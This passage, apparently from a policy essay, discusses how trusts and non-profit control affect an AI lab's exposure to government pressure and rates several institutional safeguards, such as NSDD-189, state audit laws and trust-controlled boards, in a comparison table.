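Trustees can also be vulnerable to political pressure. A trustee who runs a charity or think tank may need federal grants, and officials can threaten those grants instead of the lab. Non-profit control can even give officials power over the lab itself. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, so OpenAI needed their agreement before it restructured in 2025. They used that power to obtain safety commitments, but a hostile attorney general could have made other demands.

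A trust makes a lab less accountable, because neither voters nor shareholders can easily remove trustees who make bad decisions. This strengthens the objection that it is undemocratic for a lab to restrict what an elected government does.

### How the safeguards compare

The ratings in the table describe how much each safeguard would help an AI lab under pressure from its own government. They are judgements, and most rest on a few cases from other industries. "Strong" evidence would require several clear tests in different places, which none of these safeguards has had.

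| Safeguard | Publishing findings | Refusing uses | Criticising policy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence rules for federally funded centres | Low | None | Low | Moderate: sponsors kept the power to end the work |
| NSDD-189 | High for unclassified university research, almost none for a lab's own | None | None | Moderate: long use, with known gaps |
| State disclosure and audit laws | Medium for catastrophic risks, none for most other faults | None | None | Weak: too new |
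| Norwegian-style separation of ownership | Medium | Medium | Medium | Moderate: held in a public dispute, but relies on custom |
| Limits on the government's votes | Low | Low | Low | Moderate: informal requests got round them |
| Open bidding and protests | Low | Low | Medium, for contracts only | Moderate: one close test, the Pentagon's cloud contract |
| Replaceable models | None | Medium | Low | Weak: Google's case supports it and Anthropic's does not |
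| Separate accident investigator | Medium, because somebody else publishes | None | None | Moderate: a good record in aviation, untried in AI |
| Several customers | Medium | Medium | Medium | Moderate: helped RAND and JASON, failed against an export order |
| Trust-controlled board | Low to medium | Low to medium | Low to medium | Weak: no case separates the trust from the managers |
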